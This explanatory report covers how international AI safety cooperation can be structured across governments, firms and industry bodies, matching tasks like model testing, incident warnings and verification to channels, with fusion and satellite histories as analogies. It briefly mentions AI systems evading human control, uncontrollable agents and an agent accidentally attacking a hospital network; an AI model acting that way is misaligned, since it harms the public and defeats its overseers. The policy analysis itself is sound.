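# Structuring international AI safety cooperation: governments, firms or industry bodies

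## Who could cooperate on AI safety, and through what channels

International cooperation on AI safety includes any arrangement through which countries and AI companies share safety methods, warn each other of incidents, test each other's models or agree on limits. A government that wants a safety promise to hold in another country usually asks that country's government for it. But companies hold the models and most of the working knowledge about them, and a government can promise only what it can make those companies do. The designers of an arrangement therefore have to decide who makes the promise: a state, a firm, an organisation that rival firms run together, or several of these at once.

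In 2026 the American company Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as its most capable model, from public release and gave access to around 40 technology firms and selected institutions. An opinion article in UN Today objected that a private company had made this choice alone, with no government mandate or international oversight. The objection is fair about the decision, but at least one government had its own knowledge of the model. The British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had evaluated the model in April and shown that it could exploit security weaknesses. The institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to evaluate their models. Kendall added that many other countries were keen to learn from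 its work, which suggests that most of them had no comparable knowledge of the model.

### The channels

Cooperation can run through four kinds of bodies, or channels, and AI has a current example of each.

- Governments can deal with each other, by treaty, by memorandum or through a shared institution. In May 2026 Britain and Australia signed a memorandum under which their two AI institutes exchange information on the most capable models and may swap staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.
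- Firms can deal with each other directly or make the same promise side by side, as six technology companies did in September 2026 when they signed the White House Accord, a voluntary text on internal controls and outside auditors.
- Competing firms can fund and govern a standing organisation that sets or checks common practices. This is an industry body, and the Frontier Model Forum, which several leading AI developers founded in 2023, is the main one in AI.
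- States can set the obligations and leave part of the work to firms or private bodies, which makes a mixed arrangement. The European Union has a law on AI and a voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply with it. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the European AI Office, put the number of signatories at 27 companies in ANI's *AI Safety Connect Convenes 250 Global Leaders in New Delhi* (2026).

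Some arrangements do not fit neatly into one category. On 9 November 2026, six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories agree that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, and they undertake to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Participation is voluntary for all of them, and the states impose nothing on the companies, so the arrangement is less mixed than its list of signatories suggests. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but that the signatories set no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA considers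 the text too weak. The US Treasury secretary joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

Agreements are better classified by who sets the obligation than by who signed them. By that test, the White House Accord counts as a promise by firms, even though President Trump also signed it.

### Coordination, collaboration and cooperation

Officials use "coordination", "collaboration" and "cooperation" almost interchangeably, and there is little academic agreement on what they mean. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) defines coordination as several parties acknowledging a shared view, or agreeing to pursue common goals independently and in parallel. It defines collaboration as pursuing shared goals jointly, and uses cooperation as the umbrella term for both.

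One example of coordination is the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*, which ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed to in May 2024. The ministers reaffirmed their intent to guide AI towards good uses and recognised their growing role in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models. They also said they planned to share evaluation datasets "as appropriate" and to work out the thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe. These are plans to work together later, and the statement did not require any signatory to do a specific piece of work with another.

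Bucknall and colleagues cite joint safety research and testing by the American and British AI safety institutes as an example of collaboration. In 2024, the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The US standards agency NIST presents this as a joint evaluation in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, but the regulatory news service MLex put "joint" in quotation marks. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" in parallel, covering biological, cyber, software and safety capabilities, and then shared the results.

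Parallel work towards a common goal is almost the definition of coordination. This case counts as collaboration because both institutes had access to the same model before its public release and shared their findings with each other. The joint work was limited, though, and most international testing has probably involved about as much.

Coordination is worth distinguishing from collaboration because it requires much less. A minister can coordinate by signing an agreement, while collaboration takes staff, access to a model and a willingness to share information, some of it sensitive, such as tests of whether a model helps with chemical or nuclear weapons. Many agreements include both. Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership in October 2026. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026), the two governments will work on security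 standards that each can recognise, share more information, using intelligence-alliance channels for sensitive reports, and hold regular exchanges on evaluation methods. They have agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

### What frontier developers and AI safety institutes do

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. It runs the first tests on a new model, decides whether to release it, and picks who gets access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Ministers at the Seoul summit reaffirmed that developers have a "particular responsibility" for the safety of these systems.

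The word "frontier" has a second sense that can confuse drafters. The July 2023 white paper that introduced the term used it for highly capable general models that could also be dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely, according to a Lawfare article by some of its co-authors. The dangerous capabilities they had in mind included helping someone get weapons of mass destruction, exploiting flaws in safety-critical software, producing persuasive disinformation at scale, and evading human control.

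The two senses overlap today but may not always. The highest capability reached so far rises every few months, but a model that can help someone build a weapon stays dangerous after better models overtake it. If an arrangement admits only companies with the most capable models, it will stop covering those that fall behind, even if their models are still dangerous. If it admits companies based on how dangerous their models are, its membership will keep growing, and somebody will have to measure the danger.

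AI safety institutes do that measuring. They are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Their official names vary, and Britain's has replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its title. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders of ten countries and the European Union commended work to create and expand these institutes. In November 2024, a group of governments joined theirs into an international network. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, but it talks to the United States through a separate AI dialogue that the two governments announced in September 2026.

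The network's members share knowledge about how to measure what models can do, compare methods and try to align their practice. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they dropped "safety institutes" from its name and made it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a response to evolving priorities. The new name describes the network's work fairly accurately. The department's account mentions no power to inspect a company or stop a release.

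The institutes belong to governments, and governments use them to deal with one another, but an institute that tests by agreement depends on the company's consent, which the company can withdraw. A third country depends on both the company and the government that did the testing. Australia, for example, can learn about an American model from the UK only if the developer gave the UK access and the UK chose to share what it found, presumably leaving out anything the developer asked it to keep confidential.

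### Why states cooperate, and why firms do

Bucknall and colleagues draw on game theory to explain why rival states cooperate on strategic technology. One reason is to manage risks that are too big or too mobile for one state to handle alone. In November 2024, for example, the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a commitment that is reassuring only if both states keep it. States also cooperate for stability, by making each other's behaviour easier to predict. The Open Skies Treaty did this by letting its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft with standardised sensors over one another's territory. Finally, states cooperate to share costs that none of them wants to pay alone, as with the International Space Station and the ITER fusion project.

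A leading state may even give safety technology to a rival. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It had reason to share the design because an accidental Soviet detonation would have been bad for Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. Both conditions would have to hold before a government gave a rival an AI safety technique. The second is harder to meet because some methods that make a model safer also make it more capable.

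These motives are plausible, and each has a historical example, which is all Bucknall and colleagues claim. They think many of the motives "likely" carry over to AI. Arms control and space stations are weak evidence for that, because states owned the equipment in those cases.

Companies have their own reasons to cooperate, which may be unrelated to geopolitics. Bucknall and colleagues note that firms in rival countries may hold complementary positions in the same supply chain, and that they may want their products to work together so they can keep access to important markets. Reputation is another reason. Eileen Donahoe, a former US special envoy for digital freedom, argued at the New Delhi meeting covered by ANI that AI will not spread widely if governments, businesses and consumers do not trust its basic reliability and safety. If she is right, a developer has a commercial interest in both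 itself and its competitors appearing safe.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a reason to think that interest stops well short of what everyone else would want. In economics, a public good is something that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person's enjoyment does not use up, such as a stable climate. A low risk of AI catastrophe is also a public good. A company that spends money on safety bears the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit, while a competitor that spends nothing enjoys the same lower risk. Each company therefore has a reason to let the others pay, and total spending is too low.

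States can free-ride on each other just as firms can, so they won't necessarily succeed where firms fall short. Blomquist and colleagues see one possible exception. A very powerful state might benefit so much from safety that it would invest in it regardless of what others do, for instance by enforcing standards that mainly serve its own interests. But they also warn that great powers acting separately can speed up the race between them.

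People designing a cooperation scheme can roughly predict what each party will volunteer from its motives. Companies should be fairly willing to agree on a common test format, because it saves them from running a different test for every market. They have much less to gain from telling a competitor or a foreign government about an accident that the public has not heard of. A state that fears harm from the accident would cross its borders wants that report, but it may well be reluctant to explain how it would use the same information against a rival's systems.

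### Who favours which channel

Governments, companies and outside critics disagree about which channels to rely on. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, likened it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is also addressed to governments. The UN secretary-general António Guterres has called for such an agency, as have OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, according to Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) in *Network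 architecture for global AI policy*. President Trump and the six companies that signed the White House Accord have preferred voluntary promises by firms, and some developers have founded a standing body of their own, the Frontier Model Forum. Kerry and colleagues consider a central agency premature and want a loose network of governments, companies, experts and civil society, in which one forum can fail without bringing down the rest. They see the internet, which has no central governing body, as an encouraging example. Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch is impatient with the search for a new institution. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global accord takes years to negotiate, while the EU and the US government could enforce existing laws against the companies now, with prison terms for executives and fines in the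 billions.

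## First decision: what the arrangement has to do

Some of the disagreement about channels arises because people have different jobs in mind. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency might suit checking compliance with a limit on AI training, but it would be far too slow for two companies sharing information about how criminals get round their filters. "International cooperation on AI safety" covers both jobs, so a designer has to decide which one the arrangement is for before choosing who runs it.

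### Seven tasks and four questions

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, made an early attempt to match jobs to institutions. They listed eight functions, from supporting safety research to controlling the supply of chips, and grouped them under four possible bodies, one of which would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, drew up a list from the companies' side that includes testing each other's models, disclosing incidents and agreeing to pause. If one leaves out functions that have little to do with safety, such as widening access to AI in poorer countries, these lists and current practice suggest seven tasks:

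- Publishing safety methods: releasing a technique that makes models safer, such as a way of training them to refuse dangerous requests.
- Sharing threat and vulnerability information: telling others who is attacking or misusing models, how they do it, and which weaknesses are still open.
- Testing one another's models: letting a rival firm or a foreign institute examine a model for dangerous abilities.
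- Setting technical standards: agreeing on common definitions, test formats and procedures.
- Warning of incidents: telling others quickly that a system has caused serious harm or nearly did.
- Pacing: deliberately slowing or timing the development or release of more capable models.
- Verification: checking, by someone other than the party that made a promise, whether that party keeps it.

Four questions help match a task to a channel. The first is who holds the information, because they have to take part. The second is who can compel compliance, because they also have to take part if a voluntary promise would not be enough. The third is who is hurt if the task fails. A company has good reason to do the work well if it bears the damage itself, but less reason if most of the damage is outside harm, which falls on people other than the developers. The fourth is what a rival could learn from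 the work, because that limits how wide the membership can be.

The answers in the table are judgements, and a new law or a change in relations between two countries could alter several of them.

| Task | Who holds the information | Who can compel compliance | Who is hurt if it fails | What a rival could learn | Channel that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety methods | Developers and universities | Rarely anyone; authors choose to publish | The public, slowly, as weaker methods stay in use | The method, and any improvement in performance that comes with it | Firms and researchers directly |
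| Sharing threat information | Developers, security firms, intelligence agencies | An industry body over its members; a government at home | The firm under attack, then its users | Open weaknesses, and how the victim spots attacks | Firms or an industry body; governments for secret material |
| Testing one another's models | The developer; governments for knowledge of weapons | A government at home; elsewhere it takes consent | Users and the public, including abroad | What the model can do and how to draw it out | Firms for ordinary tests; governments for weapons-related ones |
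| Setting standards | Many parties | A government that writes the standard into law | The public, if the standard is weak | Very little | An industry body, with governments adopting the result |
| Warning of incidents | The developer, usually first | A government at home | Mostly people outside the developer | How a system failed | Mixed: firms report to their government, which warns others |
| Pacing | Developers | Governments | Whoever slows down while others do not, and the public | How far ahead a developer is | Governments |
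| Verification | Developers, data centre owners, chipmakers | Governments | Parties that kept their promise | Possibly a developer's most valuable secrets | Governments, with technical help from firms |

Publishing a safety method takes the least organisation. Whoever developed it can usually release it, and researchers already work together across the deepest political divide in AI, between the United States and China. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Since 2017 China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American authors on AI safety papers, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues for scientist-led exchanges when governments are at odds, but warns that politicians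 can co-opt or reframe the scientists' conclusions.

Publishing threat information can help attackers, because a description of an unrepaired weakness also shows how to exploit it. Whoever holds the information therefore has to choose who receives it. An industry body can require its members to share threat information through its membership rules, but it cannot require an intelligence agency to do so.

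Testing depends on access, which the developer controls. Firms can grant it to each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's models. Felstead points out that the exercise covered only publicly released models, so it came too late to influence the decision to release them. The American and British institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and governments also have the knowledge needed for a serious test of nuclear or biological weapons risks. Results can go to different audiences, and *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) reports that under the Paris Call, non-sensitive results would feed a public directory.

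An industry body is fairly well suited to setting standards because the companies know what is practical and give away little by agreeing on it. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies hope to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. It is reportedly modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Such a body cannot bind a company that stays out, but a government can do so by making the standard a condition of selling in its market.

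The United States and China are setting up a channel to warn each other of AI incidents, but the developer normally knows about an incident first. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first need rules requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's network and shutting the hospital down. Because the channel depends on each government requiring its own companies to report, the table lists a mixed arrangement for incident warnings.

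### What rivals risk by working together

What a rival could learn from a task can be reason enough to rule it out, even if everyone agrees the task is useful. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks that a state takes when it works with a rival on technical AI safety.

- The work may advance dangerous capabilities generally. Safety and performance sometimes improve together, and a safety advance can also make a system fit for uses in which it was too unreliable before. A state that wanted to be the only one with the new capability loses out even if its rival gains no more than it does.
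- The work may help the rival in particular. A state in the lead may let a follower catch up, either through the results or through the expertise and equipment it contributes.
- The work may expose sensitive information about something other than AI. To estimate how much damage a model could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers may need to know that infrastructure in detail.
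- The work may give openings for harmful acts. A partner could hide a backdoor in shared software or misuse computers that the other side provided for research.

They then compare four areas of research. Verification methods confirm claims about an AI system, such as how much computation went into training it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations measure what a model can do and how safe it is.

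| Research area | Advances capability generally | Helps a rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

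Protocols come out best because they mostly record what all the parties already know. The political danger is that states and companies use standard-setting to favour their own technology. Bucknall and colleagues cite Chinese actors who pushed standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and could then enforce them on foreign companies in China. They consider this an exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

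The case for verification methods is that they can confirm a company's claim without uncovering its secrets. An investigator who checks a company's statement that it trained a model on a particular dataset learns only whether the statement is true, whereas one who works out what the training data was has uncovered a secret. Rivals can limit their joint work to checking such statements. Some risk remains, because a partner could build in a flaw that later lets it fake compliance, and an inspector might see how a company protects its data centre. Bucknall and colleagues suggest reducing the risk of a hidden flaw by developing the methods in the open and paying people who find faults.

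Evaluations are harder because finding the worst a model can do requires techniques that bring out its best performance, and a rival can use the same techniques to get more from its own model. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" is useful in testing, and some companies now build it into their products. Rivals could still cooperate on less sensitive tests, such as how often a model produces false or biased statements. Shared infrastructure poses a simpler problem because a computer bought for safety research can also run other research.

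These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and no area scores worse than moderate. The researchers do not advise against cooperation on infrastructure or evaluations. They say they did not investigate the benefits of cooperation in any area, and a designer cannot choose a task on its risks alone. Protocols are safe largely because they contain common knowledge, so some of them may be worth little. But an agreed definition of an AI incident, which reveals no secrets, may be worth a great deal, because the American and Chinese governments could hardly run a warning channel without one.

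The favourable rating for verification applies only to joint research on methods, which two rivals can do on a test machine that holds nothing valuable. Using those methods to inspect a rival's working data centres is a separate task with much higher stakes. The comparison leaves out pacing because it covers only technical research.

Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that competitors lose little by sharing certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations, much as Boeing and Airbus compete on aircraft but collaborate on safety information. Their agreement is only weak confirmation, because they cite Bucknall and colleagues for the list and the two groups share several members. The paper is better evidence of willingness to cooperate, because its more than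 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei.

### A misuse detector and a cap on training

Two tasks from opposite ends of the table illustrate how to apply the questions. The first arises when a developer finds a way to recognise customers who collect its model's answers in bulk to train a copy, a practice known as adversarial distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about such attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part, while the other two companies and the Forum declined to comment.

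The companies hold the information, because they see the traffic to their own models. Nobody has to compel them to share it, since each one gets the others' warnings in return. They also bear the damage. An unnamed source told the newspaper that US officials put the cost to American developers at billions of dollars in profit a year. A rival that learned how the detector works could avoid it, so the exchange has to exclude the companies under suspicion. With that restriction, firms can do the whole job themselves, and security companies have long shared information about attackers in the same way.

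Firms may not share every detector so readily. A detector for customers trying to make a pathogen would mostly protect people with no connection to the firm, so the commercial reason for sharing it is weaker, even if the technical work is much the same. A government that wants firms to share this kind of detector might have to ask them to, or require it.

Now suppose that several countries agree to cap the amount of computation anyone may use to train a single model. Developers and data centre owners know what their machines are running, but a voluntary cap would bind only the companies that accept it, and any of them could withdraw. Felstead adds that a pause agreed between American competitors might break competition law, but one required by law would not. A government can bind every company on its territory, and only other governments have much chance of making it do so. If one country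 cheats, the countries that complied fall behind, and people everywhere face the risk the cap was supposed to reduce.

A cap on training is so difficult because checking it gives the rival an opportunity to learn. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a verifier has to check that declared data centres run no large undeclared jobs and that no large undeclared data centres exist. A country gives away fairly little by saying who owns its computers, but a full declaration of how they are used would contain the developers' algorithms and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which are those companies' core assets. The cap is a rule about use, so checking it leads towards the more sensitive disclosure.

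The verifier may also face a very capable opponent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. An industry body has no means of searching a foreign country for a hidden data centre, while intelligence services have some. That is a reason to run a cap through states, but states might not succeed either. Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be highly difficult.

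Two lines of work could make it less so. The first is how to reveal as little as possible to the verifier while still being able to catch violations, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as a central research problem. Casper and colleagues want research on the second, hardware mechanisms that would let a company or a state prove it is honouring a commitment while keeping its proprietary information private. This is the kind of joint research that Bucknall and colleagues consider relatively safe, and rivals could start it long before they agree on a cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out such a sequence, in which countries open secure channels between officials, track AI chips and invest in prototype verification methods, and formalise their cooperation in an agreement only in the fourth stage.

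American and Chinese officials are at the start of any such sequence. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments were setting up a direct channel for warnings and expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He had earlier suggested they could discuss protocols for responding to AI agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Neither article mentions a limit on training. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that current relations allow.

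### Safety work that also improves the product

One objection is that these tasks cannot be neatly separated, because work that makes a model safer often makes it better as well. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce answers they would rate highly. This makes the model both less likely to say harmful things and more useful. A company that shares such a method for the sake of safety improves its competitor's product, and a country that does so may strengthen its rival.

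In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely safety and capability are connected. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They weighted the benchmarks to bring out the largest differences between the models, and the resulting score captured about 71% of the variation between them. They then compared the models' capability rankings with their rankings on various safety benchmarks.

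Many of the safety benchmarks tracked capability. MT-Bench rates how well a model's conversation matches human preferences, and researchers have used it to measure alignment. It correlated at 78.7% with the capability score. Ordinary capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 67.5% on average, so MT-Bench was measuring something very close to general ability. Ren and colleagues also point to earlier techniques that made models much harder to attack without necessarily making them more capable. They found it difficult to predict which safety benchmarks would be separate from capability, and recommend that anyone proposing a new one report its correlation with capability.

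The objection is partly right. The models in the study are now old, and the numbers describe benchmarks rather than techniques. A method could make models safer at every level of ability even if more capable models also score higher on the usual safety test. Still, a government or company can't tell from the label "safety research" what it would be giving away. Before sharing a method with a rival, it could apply the method to one of its own models and measure the change in capability scores.

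That check would miss one of the routes that Bucknall and colleagues describe. Safety methods are often meant to make a system more reliable, and reliability can have competitive value. For example, a method that stops an AI agent from deleting customers' files may not raise the agent's score on any mathematics test, but it could make the agent much easier to sell.

The objection also applies to some tasks much more than others. It is strongest for publishing safety methods and for tests that depend on drawing out a model's full ability. Warning others that an agent has broken into a hospital's network, or agreeing on what counts as an incident, does very little to improve anyone's product. If the worry is that safety work overlaps with capability work, an arrangement that separates its tasks can include a rival in some and exclude it from others.

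A state might choose to share a safety method even if it helps a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that no state has an interest in a rival losing control of a superintelligent system, and that joint safety research might succeed where other initiatives fail. A government can weigh that danger to its own population against the advantage it would give the rival. A company that shared such a method would lose sales, while most of the benefit would go to others, as with other spending on safety. Firms will therefore probably be slowest to give competitors the safety methods that most improve their products, unless a government pays for the methods or requires their release.

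## Second decision: how close the technology is to the market

A firm has a commercial reason to hold back a safety method only if it sells a product or expects to. Rival states have sometimes built large research projects together in fields where nobody could sell anything yet. People who call for a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, have such projects in mind. But AI companies already sell their models, so anyone designing safety cooperation needs to know how much of that experience applies to AI.

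### The pattern and the reasoning behind it

Cooperation may change as a technology approaches the market. At first, research is expensive and nobody can sell the results, so states pool money and staff. Such research is called pre-competitive, and rivals lose little by sharing it because none of them expects to sell the results directly. When a product is close to market, companies and governments start to guard the profits they expect and share little beyond technical standards and safety information. Once the product is on sale, accidents cost the sellers money. Victims sue, insurers raise premiums, regulators shut plants, and customers who hear about one company's accident may avoid the whole industry. Competitors then have new reasons to help each other prevent accidents.

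At each stage, participants weigh the same gains and losses from cooperating. A participant saves the cost of doing all the work itself and avoids some accidents by learning from others, but it gives up the profit it could have made by keeping its results to itself and, in some technologies, a military advantage. The lost profit matters little while a product is decades away, because it may never materialise, but it matters a lot when the product is two years away. Sales then make avoiding accidents more valuable, for instance because a company fears lawsuits. This gives the company more reason to share safety knowledge, but no new reason to tell a competitor how to build a cheaper turbine.

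Capability sharing and safety sharing can therefore move in opposite directions. American nuclear operators began reviewing each other's plants only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, more than twenty years after the country's first commercial nuclear plant opened.

### Europe's failed fusion laboratory

In 1958, European physicists tried and failed to set up joint research on fusion, the process that powers the sun. Fusion ought to be an easy case for pooling research, since nobody has yet sold electricity from it. *Fusion Divided* (2024), a history that draws on archives from the time, reconstructs what went wrong.

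Until then Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had studied fusion in secret, mainly to develop hydrogen weapons. They released much of the civilian work around a United Nations conference in Geneva that September. The physicists who compared results there found that the three programmes had duplicated much of each other's work and were all much further from a reactor than they had hoped. One member of the British team came home convinced that there was no short cut to a reactor.

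In the spring, before the conference, CERN's managers had proposed a study group with Euratom, the nuclear energy organisation that six continental states had formed in 1957. It would survey the field and recommend future programmes, possibly including a European fusion centre. CERN was interested partly because it would soon finish its main accelerator and did not want to lose the engineers. But the CERN members outside Euratom, including Britain, vetoed the plan. In June, CERN's council adopted a version that let the group review existing research and make non-binding recommendations, with Euratom as an observer rather than a partner. H. L. Verry, a British adviser to CERN on finance, privately admitted that the French and Italians might see the British efforts as sabotage.

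The study group did not recommend a new laboratory. CERN's leading board then advised staying out of a field with commercial and strategic significance, and a British physicist had earlier warned about patent problems. Britain knew more about fusion than its neighbours and did not want to share too much of that knowledge, partly because it might bring business and partly because of weapons. A week after the June vote, Britain signed a defence agreement with the United States that restored their nuclear collaboration. *Fusion Divided* particularly emphasises Britain's wish to protect that privileged position. Between 1960 and 1964, Britain built its own fusion laboratory at Culham, near Oxford.

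The physicists did keep exchanging reports. They met ten times up to 1964, and about 250 people took part in total. John Adams, the accelerator engineer who chaired the group, called it "more or less a private club with no offices, no officers and no funds". Europe had managed to coordinate its fusion research but not to collaborate on it.

European countries later collaborated on fusion mainly because of its cost. In 1968 the head of Culham still saw no pressing need for a single central facility. Two years later Britain's atomic energy authority thought closer collaboration was becoming important because the next experiments needed very large equipment. Britain joined the European Community in 1973, and Culham became the site of the Joint European Torus, the first fusion machine on which European countries worked together. By then fusion was, if anything, slightly closer to the market than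 in 1958.

### What ITER pools, and what private money has changed

China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States share the cost of ITER, a still larger experimental reactor under construction in southern France since 2007. Members contribute partly in cash but mostly in kind, by paying laboratories and companies, usually at home, to make components. *Global Fusion Energy Trends*, a report from Fusion for Energy, the EU body that manages Europe's share of the project, puts the in-kind contributions for 2022 to 2025 at €2.12 billion for the EU, €0.55 billion for the United States, €0.46 billion for Japan and €0.43 billion for China. Although the members share the reactor, each keeps the manufacturing experience it gains from its own components.

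ITER is easier to share because it will not sell electricity in competition with its members. Each member has its own plans for what comes afterwards, as ITER's *A flurry of government plans* shows. China has set up a state-owned fusion company and wants a demonstration reactor as a bridge between ITER and commercial plants. Japan has put the "industrialization of fusion energy" at the centre of its strategy. Indian representatives at an ITER event described their country's participation as the foundation for an Indian fusion industry. The members are treating ITER as pre-competitive work and preparing to compete once it is done.

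Private investors are funding fusion before ITER is finished. Fusion for Energy counted €20.35 billion of public and private funding mobilised or formally committed between 2022 and 2025 by China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States. About €4.45 billion of this was private, more than the €3.56 billion that these parties contributed to ITER in kind. American companies raised over half of the private money. China directed roughly €3.73 billion of public money to state-controlled commercial companies. Outside China, private companies hold the largest patent portfolios. Most Chinese patents have no counterpart abroad, which suggests that their owners are mainly protecting their position in the Chinese market.

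These figures show where the money goes, but they cover a single four-year period, so they cannot show that it has moved away from joint work. They also mix money already spent with commitments and companies' registered capital. Commercial fusion may still be a long way off. Microsoft and Google have agreed to buy fusion power from two American companies, but only if those companies finish plants that do not yet work. Even so, expected profit is enough to change behaviour, and private companies can then overtake a shared project. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER is nine years behind schedule and that private start-ups are on track to outpace it.

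Although some sharing has shrunk, ITER's council asked the project in November 2023 to engage with private fusion companies. *ITER hosting private sector workshop* (Coblentz, 2024) announced a first meeting with representatives of more than 30 start-ups, at which ITER would mostly hear how it could help them. Coblentz is ITER's head of communication, so his article is better evidence of the project's intentions than of any benefit to the companies.

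The supply chain is firmer evidence. Private fusion companies spent $434 million on components and services in 2024, nearly twice as much as the year before, according to ITER's *Innovative investments fuel a growing supply chain*. A manager at Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a leading American company, said much of its spending was going to suppliers that had qualified through ITER. Public money had trained contractors that competing companies could all hire without showing each other their designs.

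Regulators have also started before any fusion plants are on sale. Fusion for Energy finds that all five governments increasingly favour rules that depend on how dangerous a fusion plant is. Britain and the United States regulate fusion outside the system they use for ordinary reactors, while China includes it in its Atomic Energy Law. So in fusion, regulatory pressure has overlapped with the race to make the first sales, whereas the pattern places it after them.

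### INTELSAT: a joint product for sale

Satellite communication is a harder test because the partners intended from the beginning to sell the product. In August 1964 a group of governments founded INTELSAT to build a single global commercial satellite system. The two founding texts are in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966).

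Governments signed the first agreement. Each government then either signed the second, known as the Special Agreement, or named a telecoms operator to sign it. West Germany named its post office and Japan named the company Kokusai Denshin Denwa, while France signed for itself. The United States named the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a privately owned company with a legal mandate to establish a global system together with organisations from other countries (COMSAT 1978).

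The pairing divided the work sensibly. Governments agreed on the purpose and the rules. The signatories of the Special Agreement paid for the satellites, at an estimated cost of $200 million, and owned them in proportion to their payments. The treaty left each government's dealings with its operator to national law. If a government withdrew, its operator dropped out automatically. Comsat managed the system under a committee on which the operators voted.

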